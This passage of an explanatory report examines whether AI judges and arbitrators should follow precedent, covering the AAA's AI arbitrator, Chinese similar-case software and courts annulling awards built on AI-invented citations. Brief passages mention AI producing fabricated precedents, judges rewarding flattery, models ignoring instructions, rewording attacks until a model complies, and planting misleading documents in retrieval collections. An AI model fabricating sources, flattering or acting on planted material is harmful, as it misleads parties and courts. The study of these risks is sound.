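The third check needs cases that people have already decided. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a company can also use a sample of such cases to correct the judge's average for bias. A shop could then estimate how many of last month's refusals were wrong, but it still wouldn't know whether Ben's was one of them.

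## What do courts and arbitration bodies that use AI do about consistency?

Courts and arbitration bodies mostly deal with the risks of AI by making a person responsible for every decision. That can catch mistakes in a single case, but it does less to make the outcomes of similar cases consistent, because the person normally reads one case at a time. Two institutions also use past decisions on a large scale. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that runs private dispute resolution, built an AI arbitrator from its past awards. Chinese courts tell judges to search for similar cases, and some courts use software that flags judgments that look unusual.

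| Question | AAA's AI arbitrator | Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Where do past decisions enter? | In training, and possibly in retrieval | In the judge's own search, and in software that compares judgments |
| Who may depart from them? | The human arbitrator, who can rewrite any part of the draft | The judge, though the highest court's selected cases carry more weight |
| Must the decision give reasons? | Yes, brief ones, but they need not mention past awards | Yes, and they must respond if a party relies on one of those selected cases |
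| What can outsiders see? | Claims of consistency, but not the awards | Some of the judgments |

### How the AAA's AI arbitrator works

The AAA launched its AI arbitrator in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without hearing witnesses. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) calls it the first AI tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards. Both sides must agree to use it. A case then goes through four steps:

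1. The parties file their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties comment on the summaries.
2. The AI analyses the main issues, and a human arbitrator gives feedback on the analysis.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasoning.
4. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the result.

According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* product page, the parties never see the analysis or the draft. They therefore can't tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it unchanged.

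Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's (AAA) AI arbitrator had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to consent. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes. In July 2026 it still handled only claims for money and could not give binding awards in California, according to the AAA's *Release Notes*. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* says the AAA expects to extend it eventually to areas such as consumer and employment law.

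### Precedents that nobody can read

Arbitration awards are mostly confidential, and one tribunal's award generally doesn't bind the next. The American Arbitration Association trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and on examples labelled by experts, according to its *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). If those awards influence the AI's drafts, they work as a hidden form of precedent.

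Suppose that builders who gave notice of a delay by phone usually lost in the old awards, because the arbitrators insisted on written notice. The AI might learn this pattern and draft an award against a builder, Elena. She can't read the earlier awards, distinguish them or argue that they were wrong, as she could with earlier decisions in court, because she doesn't know which awards the system learned from or what they decided. The AAA would probably struggle to tell her too, because training spreads each example's influence across the whole model.

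The strength of this influence is unclear. Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*, an extract from a Verge article, says the system runs on OpenAI's models. "Training" could therefore mean adjusting such a model on the awards, or using them to write and test instructions for it. The AAA's launch announcement also mentions a library of structured legal prompts. The awards could have shaped the outcomes, or mainly the format and style of the reasoning.

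The old awards may also conflict. If arbitrators split 60–40 on whether a phone call counts as notice, a model that always follows the majority will be more consistent than they were. But it will turn a close question into a rule without anyone having decided that the minority was wrong. The AI judges that marked the Thai bar exam did something similar when almost all of them agreed with the two lenient examiners rather than the strict one.

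The system could also draw on past awards by searching for them when it decides a case. In *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the American Arbitration Association's technology chief, Diana Didia, says that the system retrieves material from defined collections so that its legal reasoning meets "a high bar of consistency and accuracy". The article does not specify whether those collections include old awards. If they do, the experiments on showing past cases to AI judges are directly relevant, including the finding that a past case's facts can influence a verdict even when the judge ignores its outcome.

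The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) seem to allow little of that kind of search. The AI and the human arbitrator may consider only the positions, arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. Read strictly, this would exclude an old award that neither side had submitted, but it can't remove what a model has already learned from 1,500 awards.

Parties may also choose a non-binding award, which gives them an opinion on their dispute that they do not have to accept. The rules then require them to agree not to cite the award as evidence in any other arbitration or lawsuit, which prevents its open use as a precedent. However, the AAA has used other awards to build the arbitrator.

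### What human review does to consistency

A human arbitrator can correct a bad draft, but review can also make outcomes less consistent. Suppose the AI writes the same mistaken draft in two identical disputes, and each reviewing arbitrator has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake. Half the time, one arbitrator will correct the mistake and the other will sign the draft, so people in the same position will get different awards. Without review, both awards would be wrong in the same way. Review is still worth having because it halves the expected number of wrong awards.

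Reviewers may also favour the draft. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 corrected fewer errors when it saw an earlier wrong label, and human arbitrators may respond similarly to a well-written draft. Identical disputes would then usually end in the same award, but the arbitrator's signature would be weaker evidence that the award was right.

After the award, a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator can't reconsider the decision itself, so this procedure would not help Elena even if she learned that another builder had won on the same facts.

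Didia says the AAA scores the system's performance continuously, watches for decline and sends problems to the teams responsible. She also says operators need to revalidate a system after an upgrade to its underlying model. Her article gives no figures on how many outcomes such an upgrade changes.

The product page has figures for cost and speed but none for consistency. It describes its speed figures, 20% to 25% faster than ordinary arbitration, as early results. But the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same range in October 2025, before the launch, so the figures can't originally have come from finished cases. When the AAA announced the system, Didia said that it "delivers consistent, transparent results", a claim that at that stage could also only have rested on testing.

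Software faults can also cause similar cases to get different treatment. According to the July 2026 release notes, the AAA had fixed a fault that let the system work on an award before its analysis of the issues was complete. But the analysis still sometimes failed to appear, and a summary page could wrongly state that the claimant had filed no position statement. The AAA asks users to report such problems so it can check that the arbitrator has everything. If one arbitrator gets the analysis and another doesn't, two similar claims go through different processes, although careful arbitrators could still reach the same answer.

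Outsiders may get some chance to test the system. Quinn Emanuel describes a companion tool, the Resolution Simulator, that predicts an outcome from one party's submission using the same kind of analysis. A researcher could submit the same invented dispute several times, then change one irrelevant fact. But a party could also try different wordings until the tool predicts a win, a version of the "prompt shopping" that worried Purushothama and colleagues. That wording might still fail in a real case, where the other side also makes a submission.

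Regulation could produce better records. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the European Union's AI Act classes systems that help courts apply the law to facts as high-risk, along with similar systems used in arbitration. Providers of these systems must meet requirements for accuracy and robustness, and those who deploy them must keep logs. An auditor would need those logs to check whether the decisions are consistent.

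### Arbitrus and the claim of perfect consistency

The makers of Arbitrus, another system for deciding disputes, claim much more than the AAA does. Their paper *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead* (Kieffaber and colleagues, 2025) starts from an experiment in which the legal scholar Jonathan Choi asked ChatGPT five legal questions, each in 2,000 different wordings, and got varying answers. They argue that a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of several fixed categories, avoids this problem. They say Arbitrus is a classifier and not a language model, which would put it outside the meaning of "AI judge" used here.

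Kieffaber and colleagues tested whether rewording a question changed Arbitrus's answer, in what they call a "mini-Choi test". They report perfect consistency across all the wordings and no invented material. The test did not measure whether Arbitrus gives matching verdicts on similar disputes, or whether its verdicts are correct.

A system can also get a perfect score on a small test and still be somewhat inconsistent. If it gives the same answer to 100 randomly chosen rewordings, as many as 3% of all possible rewordings could still plausibly change its answer. These results also come from the product's makers, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test.

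Kieffaber and colleagues also argue that a judge's highest purpose is "amendable consistency". Being amendable matters as much as being consistent, because a system that always gives the same wrong answer is useful only if someone can find the mistake and change the answer for everyone. A rewording test doesn't check whether that is possible.

### Invented precedents in Quebec and India

In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitration award because the arbitrator had delegated too much of the work to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award over AI-generated reasoning. Unlike the AAA's arbitrator, this one was supposed to decide the case personally.

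The dispute was about a care home operator's claim for back pay from a public health institution. The arbitrator dismissed the claim because the operator's association had missed a deadline in its agreement with the government. The award presented this as settled law, citing an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration that had supposedly accepted a 30-day limit. Sookman (2026) translates excerpts of the judgment, which show that none of these sources existed. The reference for the earlier arbitration resembled that of a real decision, but the real decision concerned a 30-day limit in the Labour Code, not in a contract.

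The invented sources made the award look consistent with a line of past decisions, which may be more misleading than citing no precedents. They were also the only legal sources the arbitrator relied on in the award's reasoning. The court concluded that the arbitrator had probably delegated the decision and failed to check the result. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator, but said that minor use of AI or a less important false reference might not justify the same outcome.

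The court rejected the other main challenge, that the award conflicted with Quebec's time limits for lawsuits. The case note Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that a court asked to annul an award can't review whether the arbitrator got the law right. This also limits what the ruling does for consistency. A party can challenge an award for relying on fake precedents, but a conflict with real awards in similar disputes would normally concern the merits, which the court won't reopen.

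Arbitration Matters adds that parties who agree to let AI decide would have very little room to seek annulment on this ground. The AAA's users agree to both an AI draft and human review, which puts them in between. If an arbitrator signed a draft without reading it, a party could argue that it never received the review it agreed to.

The court said that computer programs follow set logic to a predetermined result, and that such rigidity is incompatible with discretion. This worry fits simple rule-based programs better than language models. When Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked models the same close legal questions repeatedly, the models often gave both answers. A judge who used one of those models for a discretionary decision might get too much variation.

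Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Beyond the Courtroom* reports that on 2 July 2026 India's Supreme Court condemned two company-law tribunals for relying on material invented by AI "as if it were a precedent". A month earlier, the court had published draft regulations on AI in courts. They would require AI to be "strictly subservient to human judgment" and make the human decision-maker solely accountable.

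These principles affect consistency only indirectly, because an AI system's suggestion can't bind a judge, even if the system has given the same suggestion in a hundred similar cases. Uniform suggestions could still narrow the differences between judges, but only to the extent that judges accept them. If lenient judges accept only lenient suggestions and strict judges accept only strict ones, the differences between them could remain.

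### Similar-case search in China

Chinese courts explicitly use past decisions when judging new cases. China has a civil-law system, so past judgments are not formally a source of law. But in July 2020, the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest court, issued guiding opinions on searching for similar cases. Under these opinions, a past case is similar if its basic facts, points in dispute and legal questions match those of the new case.

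Judges have to search for past cases mainly when the law has no clear or uniform rule, when a case goes to a meeting of specialist judges or a committee of senior ones, or when a supervising judge requires it. They start with the Supreme People's Court's "guiding cases", which it selects for other courts to use. They then search its other model cases and judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next court up and their own court. Except among guiding cases, they should give priority to decisions from the last three years.

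In China, a court should decide in line with a similar guiding case unless newer law conflicts with that case or a newer guiding case has replaced it. Judges may consult other similar cases but don't have to. If a party relies on a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court used it and why. When past decisions conflict, judges consider factors such as the rank of the courts, the dates, and whether a committee of senior judges discussed the case. In 2024 the Supreme People's Court also opened a national library of selected cases and told judges to search it.

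This is closer to precedent than anything in the AAA's rules. The losing party can at least point to a guiding case and demand a response. But Chinese courts don't publish every judgment and have published far fewer since 2021, so litigants may be unable to find the ordinary cases that are available to a judge or a program.

Typical deviation software extracts facts from the case file, such as the offence, the amount stolen and any earlier convictions. It then finds past judgments with similar facts, works out the usual range of sentences and issues a warning if the new sentence falls outside it. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court listed such warnings among the uses of AI it supports in court management. In the same document, the court said that AI may not decide cases in place of judges and that AI output is only for reference.

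A sentence that triggers a warning is unusual but not necessarily wrong. The judge may know something that the software did not extract, such as that the thief returned the money before anyone noticed. *Automating Fairness?* (Stern, Liebman, Roberts and Wang, 2021) cautions that the data behind Chinese court software are incomplete, that the algorithms are often untested, and that the software could weaken judges' authority. A judge who has to justify every unusual sentence to a supervisor may find it easier to give the usual one. Chinese judges and scholars have also complained that search tools return cases that have similar wording but differ on the point in dispute.

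Evidence of the effects is mostly indirect. Courts rarely cite guiding cases, but *Detecting the Influence of the Chinese Guiding Cases*, by Chen, Li, Cai and Ash, found that they also borrow from them without attribution. The study searched local judgments for passages that matched the wording of guiding cases, and it concludes that the cases matter more than citations alone suggest. Past decisions can therefore have a hidden influence even in a system that asks judges to discuss them openly. The study doesn't test whether similar cases now have more similar outcomes, and it doesn't measure the effect of deviation warnings.

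The warnings can also change the limits that trigger them. Suppose sentences follow a bell curve, the software flags any that are more than two standard deviations from the average, and each judge who gets a warning moves the sentence just inside the limit. The standard deviation of the new sentences will be about 4% smaller. If the software recalculates its limits from these, it will flag some sentences it would previously have accepted, although no court has decided that they are too harsh or too lenient.

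## Should AI judges be bound by precedent?

Whether an AI judge should have to follow past decisions depends on its job. A refund desk has good reasons to follow its past rulings until someone with authority overrules them, and so does an exam board within a single exam. A model that scores other models is better off not seeing its earlier verdicts. A duty to follow past decisions without exception is hard to justify in any of these roles.

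Researchers who want AI systems to use precedents mostly want past cases to explain vague rules, which is less than stare decisis demands.

### Cases as explanations of rules

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares language models to judges. A judge finds patterns in past decisions and extends them to a new case, and a model does something similar with its training data. Both often find several ways to extend a pattern and need values to choose among them. Developers give models those values as written principles. Caputo objects that a model told to be "just" has only a rough sense of the word from its training data, so nobody can predict how it will handle a new situation.

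Caputo's remedy is to pair principles with decided cases. Anthropic once had about 1,000 people propose and vote on principles for its models. Caputo would have a model turn such principles into test cases for the participants to decide. Suppose one person chose fairness and another chose generosity, but both would pay Amira. Their agreement gives the model a decided case to follow, even though they would justify the decision differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement.

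Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, add that law becomes more complete as people dispute its meaning in court and rulings accumulate. The rules that companies write for their models contain far fewer worked applications. OpenAI's, for example, explain "uphold fairness" with only a few short scenarios. At the refund desk, "faulty" could gain meaning the way legal terms do. After Amira's ruling, it would include hinges that snap in ordinary use, and after Carla's, it would exclude hinges the customer had glued.

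These are good reasons to keep and consult a record of cases, but weaker reasons to make it binding. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who wrote that precedent "constrains judges in some cases to follow decisions they do not agree with". A case that explains "faulty" mainly helps a judge who is unsure what the word means. It doesn't help a judge who has concluded that the explanation was a mistake decide whether to follow it.

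### What became of the case repository

The most concrete proposal came from the University of Washington. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Case Repositories*, set out four steps for building a collection of precedents, and tried parts of the process on requests for legal advice:

1. Collect real questions. The team gathered 33, many of them from a Reddit forum. In one, the owner of a mobile-game company that sells user data asked what its legal strategy should be.
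2. Ask experts which facts matter. In six workshops, 20 legal experts considered five kinds of answer, from a refusal to specific legal advice. They named facts that would change their choice, such as whether children play the game.
3. Have a language model write variations that change those facts.
4. Ask members of the public to rate how appropriate and how harmful each answer would be.

Any model could then consult the collection when a new question came up. But the team suggests that cases on which people have no firm view may make poor precedents. Leaving them out would make the collection more reliable, but it would also remove many of the close calls where precedent is most useful.

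Another weakness of the machine-written variations is that nobody has argued them. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that US federal courts may not give advisory opinions (rulings without a real dispute) because these would produce groundless rules. Someone who invents a case can easily leave out an awkward fact that a real opponent would have raised.

Caputo objects instead that experts decide in advance which differences between cases count, which excludes other people's views. Caputo would let a model vary the cases freely and have the public decide which differences matter. But any two cases differ in endless ways, so a model without guidance could produce many variations that change only trivial details, such as the colour of a kettle.

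The team was one of ten that OpenAI chose to fund from nearly 1,000 applicants, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI planned to try out the teams' prototypes for steering its models. Caputo reported in the 2024 essay that nobody had yet used the approach to train a model, and has since begun working with the Washington team.

Some of the same researchers later used cases to help write rules. Feng, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *PolicyPad*, observed 19 workshops in which nine mental-health experts helped OpenAI draft rules for its models. The experts repeatedly wanted to test drafts on realistic conversations, so the researchers built software that lets a group edit a rule and immediately see how a model applies it. In a test with 22 experts, the groups produced more novel rules than they did with a simpler tool, including clearer guidance on when a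 model should refer someone to a human. Novel rules aren't necessarily better, and the study didn't measure whether models applied them consistently.

*PolicyCraft* (2024) reports a similar use of cases in two university courses. Students who debated specific cases while writing course policies reached more agreement than students whose software didn't guide them to use cases, and their policies got more support from other students.

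*Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later compared training models on long safety rules with training them on a short rule and example cases. The researchers then tested the models with software that rewords harmful requests until a model complies. For a small Llama model, a score for harmful answers fell from 38.4 before training to 33.9 with the long rules and 27.5 with the cases. The cases may not explain the whole difference, because the rule that came with them was also shorter. When the researchers showed the same model this material as it answered, without training it, the score rose to 63.8 with the long rules and 58.2 with the cases.

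This is evidence that examples can teach a rule better than a longer rule does, but not that precedent should be binding, because the study didn't address whether the model should follow an example it had reason to reject.

### Objections to binding an AI judge

If precedent is binding, a mistaken ruling gets repeated, and each repetition makes it look better established. Yao and colleagues mention a partial remedy from software design, which is to delete or correct stored cases that disagree with the cases most similar to them. This can catch one wrong refund among many correct refusals, but not a mistake that later verdicts have copied, because then the similar cases all agree. The desk would therefore also need to decide a sample of claims from the policy alone, and someone should review any ruling that those verdicts keep contradicting.

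A model may also lack the authority to set precedent. Kolt and colleagues trace the legitimacy of law to public institutions that people can hold to account, and nobody elected or appointed the refund desk's model. If its verdict on Amira binds later customers, the model has in effect written part of the shop's policy. But the shop is entitled to set its own policy, and head office can adopt the ruling. The model makes policy even without precedent, because a desk that pays 70% of customers with snapped hinges has a policy of paying 70% of them, even though nobody chose it.

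That answer works less well for a public body, such as a benefits office, which can't let a software supplier make law. An accountable official would have to adopt each ruling openly. Asking a panel of the public to decide the cases wouldn't fully solve the problem either. Many of the teams that OpenAI funded found that people's views changed often, even from day to day, so a ruling might depend on when the panel met.

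The best objection to precedent at a refund desk is that the shop can amend its rules. If the policy doesn't mention snapped hinges, head office can add them the same day. A court needs precedents partly because it can't rewrite a statute. Clearer rules also reduced disagreement between AI judges in experiments by He and colleagues.

Still, head office can't fill a gap until it learns about it, and the desk has to answer Ben in the meantime. As He and colleagues also point out, lawmakers may leave a rule open on purpose, to fit circumstances they can't foresee. He and colleagues argue that this is risky for AI systems, which lack the institutions that courts have to guard against misreadings. Precedent could be one such institution. Amira's ruling could bind the desk until head office writes an answer into the policy, and then lapse. The record would stay short, and customers could read the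 policy without searching through old claims.

Parties can also look for favourable precedents, or manufacture them. A builder with hundreds of similar disputes before the same AI arbiter could settle the ones it expects to lose, so that only its wins become precedents. A noisy judge makes this easier. If a weak claim succeeds 30% of the time, a party who files ten such claims has a 97% chance of winning at least once, and can then cite that win in every later case. Attackers can also plant misleading documents in the collections that models search.

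Courts face the first of these tactics too, but an AI system can limit them. It can search for precedents itself and show both sides the same results. It can also wait to treat a verdict as a precedent until a reviewer has compared it with the verdicts on similar claims, which would reveal the nine losses as well as the one win. Selective settlement is harder to stop, because a settled case leaves no ruling to compare.

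The last objection applies to judges used for measurement. A benchmark score averages many verdicts on the assumption that their errors will largely cancel out. If judges copy earlier verdicts, the errors don't cancel. By the formula for panels of judges, 100 verdicts whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are only as informative as about three independent ones. Earlier items can influence a model's scores even when it isn't required to follow precedent. Yao and colleagues cite a study in which models rated documents as less relevant after seeing highly relevant ones.

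A measuring instrument still needs a stable standard, but a fixed set of examples with agreed scores can provide one. Every new answer is then compared with the same examples, regardless of the order in which answers arrive. A badly chosen example will bias all the scores in the same direction, but a researcher can replace it and score everything again. With a growing chain of precedents, the standard would depend on which answers came first.

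### Re-deciding old cases

When a court overrules a precedent, it usually lacks the resources to rehear everything it decided under the old rule. A refund desk could have its AI model reread 10,000 old claims and pay everyone it wrongly refused. This weakens the objection that precedent entrenches mistakes, because customers can still be repaid even if a mistake lasted a year. It also removes much of the unfairness between people who claimed before and after the correction.

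Rerunning the judge would be a bad way to do this, because its verdicts vary from run to run. If 4% of verdicts change on any rerun, about 400 of the 10,000 will change for reasons unrelated to the correction. If a shop pays every customer whose refusal becomes an approval, each rerun will also increase the number of claims it pays. A claim with a 30% chance of approval on each run has an 83% chance of being approved at least once in five runs.

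The desk should therefore reopen only the claims that the old ruling affected, and reconsider only the question it got wrong. To do this, the desk needs a record of which precedents each verdict relied on, which the method Chen and Zhang tested produces. They suggest that this record would also help auditors see why two judges disagreed.

Even a careful review will miss customers who never claimed because they had heard that the shop refused snapped hinges, since they aren't in the record. Others claimed but left out facts that didn't matter under the old ruling. If the shop used to refuse every broken hinge, Ben had no reason to explain how his broke, so the desk may have to write to him before it can decide his claim again.

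In other cases the desk could correct the mistake but shouldn't, sometimes because someone has relied on it, as Amira did with her refund. The shop can cover the cost of its own mistakes, so it should pay the customers it wrongly refused and leave the others alone. An arbiter between two companies can't do this, because any money it gives to one must come from the other.

Finality is another reason, since parties go to arbitration partly to end their dispute. If each model upgrade were grounds for reopening old awards, the winner could never safely spend the money, and the loser would have a reason to wait for the next upgrade. Unless the parties agreed to such reviews in advance, a corrected ruling should apply only to disputes that are still open. Exam results also become hard to reopen once universities have used them to allocate places, because an exam board can raise a pupil's mark but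 can't easily take a place away from someone else.

### Applying Kornhauser's courts to AI judges

Kornhauser concluded that stare decisis is hard to justify once one specifies the court and the practice exactly. The table applies the four courts in that analysis to AI judges, an extension Kornhauser did not propose.

| AI system | Kornhauser's court | Reason to follow past rulings | Alternative that courts lack |
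|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed model | One judge hears every case | Irrelevant details could still split like cases | Run the model several times and vote |
| Successive versions of a model | Judges serve one after another | An upgrade could change the shop's policy without anyone deciding to | Test the new version on old cases before switching |
| Several models at once | Equal judges share the cases | The result could depend on which model is free | Send every case to the same model |
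| A model whose work another model reviews | Higher judges supervise lower ones | The reviewer may have more evidence or better judgment | Let the reviewer decide every case |

The case for precedent is weakest when a single fixed model decides every case. Its values don't change, so a precedent mainly protects customers from random variation in its rulings, and a majority vote over repeated runs can remove much of that. Voting can't correct a bias against Ben's shorter message, but a precedent could help him if the model matches his claim to Amira's. A fixed model can take account of changes in the world only if someone tells it about them, and following the old ruling may then be a mistake.

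Precedent is more useful when a new version of a model replaces an old one. A new human judge may also bring new values, but someone appointed that judge. If a shop uses a model to decide refund claims, an upgrade may change its refund policy because the supplier was trying to improve something else. Following past rulings can keep the policy steady until the shop has compared the two versions on old claims. If the new version decides some of them differently, its reasons may show that an old ruling was wrong, but the shop should decide whether to overturn it.

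When several models share the work, the outcome of a customer's claim can depend on which model handles it, just as an asylum seeker's can depend on which judge hears the case. Courts have to divide cases because each judge has limited time, but companies more often divide claims to save money, for example by sending small ones to a cheap model. A company could usually avoid this inconsistency by using one model for similar claims, so precedent is a second-best solution.

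A reviewing model that reads the same file as the first model may add little, especially since strong models tend to make the same mistakes. There is more reason for its decisions to bind the first model if it has more evidence, compares many similar cases at once, or passes difficult ones to a person. Caputo suggests another kind of reviewer, a program that learns from past cases and checks whether a judge's new decision fits them. It could detect a break with precedent, but not whether the precedent was right.

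### Three strengths of duty

The weakest useful duty is to give reasons for departing from a past decision. If the desk refuses Ben, it has to mention Amira's refund and explain how his claim differs from hers or why her refund was a mistake. According to Kolt and colleagues, requiring reasons lets people check the decision and treats those affected as able to understand and challenge it. But they acknowledge that current methods often fail to reveal why a model gave its answer. In the Airbnb experiment, the stated reasons left out the influence of past cases.

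Software could make the duty stricter by accepting only differences in approved factors. But the desk could still declare Amira's refund a mistake, so Ben would get an explanation, though not necessarily a refund.

Under a stronger duty, the desk follows past rulings unless a reviewer overrules them. It may distinguish Carla's claim, but if it just thinks Amira's ruling was wrong, it still pays Ben and reports its doubts. The strongest duty is to follow every applicable ruling with no way to overrule it, as the House of Lords did before 1966.

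In an invented example, a first ruling has a 20% chance of being wrong, and 50 identical claims follow. A judge who decides each claim afresh also has an independent 20% chance of error each time. A reviewer examines the first ruling after ten of these claims and overrules it 80% of the time if it is wrong and 5% of the time if it is right.

| Duty | Expected wrong verdicts out of 50 | Are identical claims treated alike? |
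|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | No, two claims differ 32% of the time |
| Follow always | 10 | Yes |
| Follow unless a reviewer overrules | 5.2 | Yes, except before and after an overruling |
| The same, and re-decide the first ten claims | 4 | Yes |

A judge that always follows precedent makes no more mistakes on average than one with no duty to follow it, but its mistakes are concentrated, with all 50 verdicts wrong one time in five and none wrong otherwise. Review reduces both the average number of mistakes and their concentration, but only if the reviewer is competent. A reviewer who overturned 20% of correct rulings would bring the expected number of wrong verdicts in the third row back up to 10. The table omits a duty to give reasons because its effect depends on how often the judge departs from precedent and whether it does so for good reasons.

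The example also assumes that fresh verdicts are independent, which favors the judge with no duty to follow precedent. A model that misreads the policy will probably misread it for most of the 50 claims. In that case, precedent adds little consistency, and a reviewer who can find the mistake is even more valuable.

Telling a model how to treat precedent doesn't guarantee that it will comply. DeepSeek moved towards past verdicts even when told to disregard them, while some larger models did not. A shop that wants precedents to bind would be safer building that duty into the software, as Chen and Zhang did by letting the relevant cases decide. The shop would then have to check that the model selects the right cases, because a mistake in that selection would decide the claim.

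### Evaluators, graders and arbiters

Evaluators should not have to follow their past verdicts. They need to judge each case independently by a fixed standard, which doesn't require seeing earlier verdicts. Nobody has a right to keep a benchmark score that came from a mistake, so researchers can usually score every system again and publish a correction. A binding mistake could be especially harmful in training. Scattered errors give a model no consistent pattern to learn, but a judge that reliably overrates flattery can train the model to flatter, and rescoring old answers later wouldn't undo that training.

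Graders need a stronger duty to follow precedent, but only within one exam. For the missing citation that divided the Thai examiners, a senior examiner should decide once how to mark it, the AI judge should follow that ruling, and the board should re-mark earlier scripts before it releases any results. If the examiner later changes the ruling, the board can re-mark the scripts again. Next year's exam will have different questions, and the board can write what it learned into the new mark scheme. Graders then need only give a reason for departing from an old ruling.

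Each script should still get its own mark, because precedents are rulings on points such as missing citations, not the marks that earlier candidates received. If the AI judge sees that an earlier candidate got a 7, it may copy that mark without noticing that the new answer is worse.

The case for precedent is strongest for arbiters, because people plan around their decisions and compare their results with other people's. At a refund desk, the model should follow rulings that head office has adopted, report any that seem wrong, and leave overruling to a person. Customers should be able to read the rulings, and the shop should write the ones it uses often into its policy and repay people it wrongly refused. If nobody has reviewed an earlier verdict, the model should only have to give reasons for departing from it, since the first answer to a close call may have been little better than chance.

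In formal arbitration, a past award that the parties can't read shouldn't bind an AI arbitrator, even if following it would make the results more consistent. If an institution published anonymised awards and the parties agreed to their use, it would be reasonable to require the arbitrator to explain any departure from them. A stricter duty to follow past awards would need someone with the power to overrule bad ones, and arbitration generally has no court of appeal.
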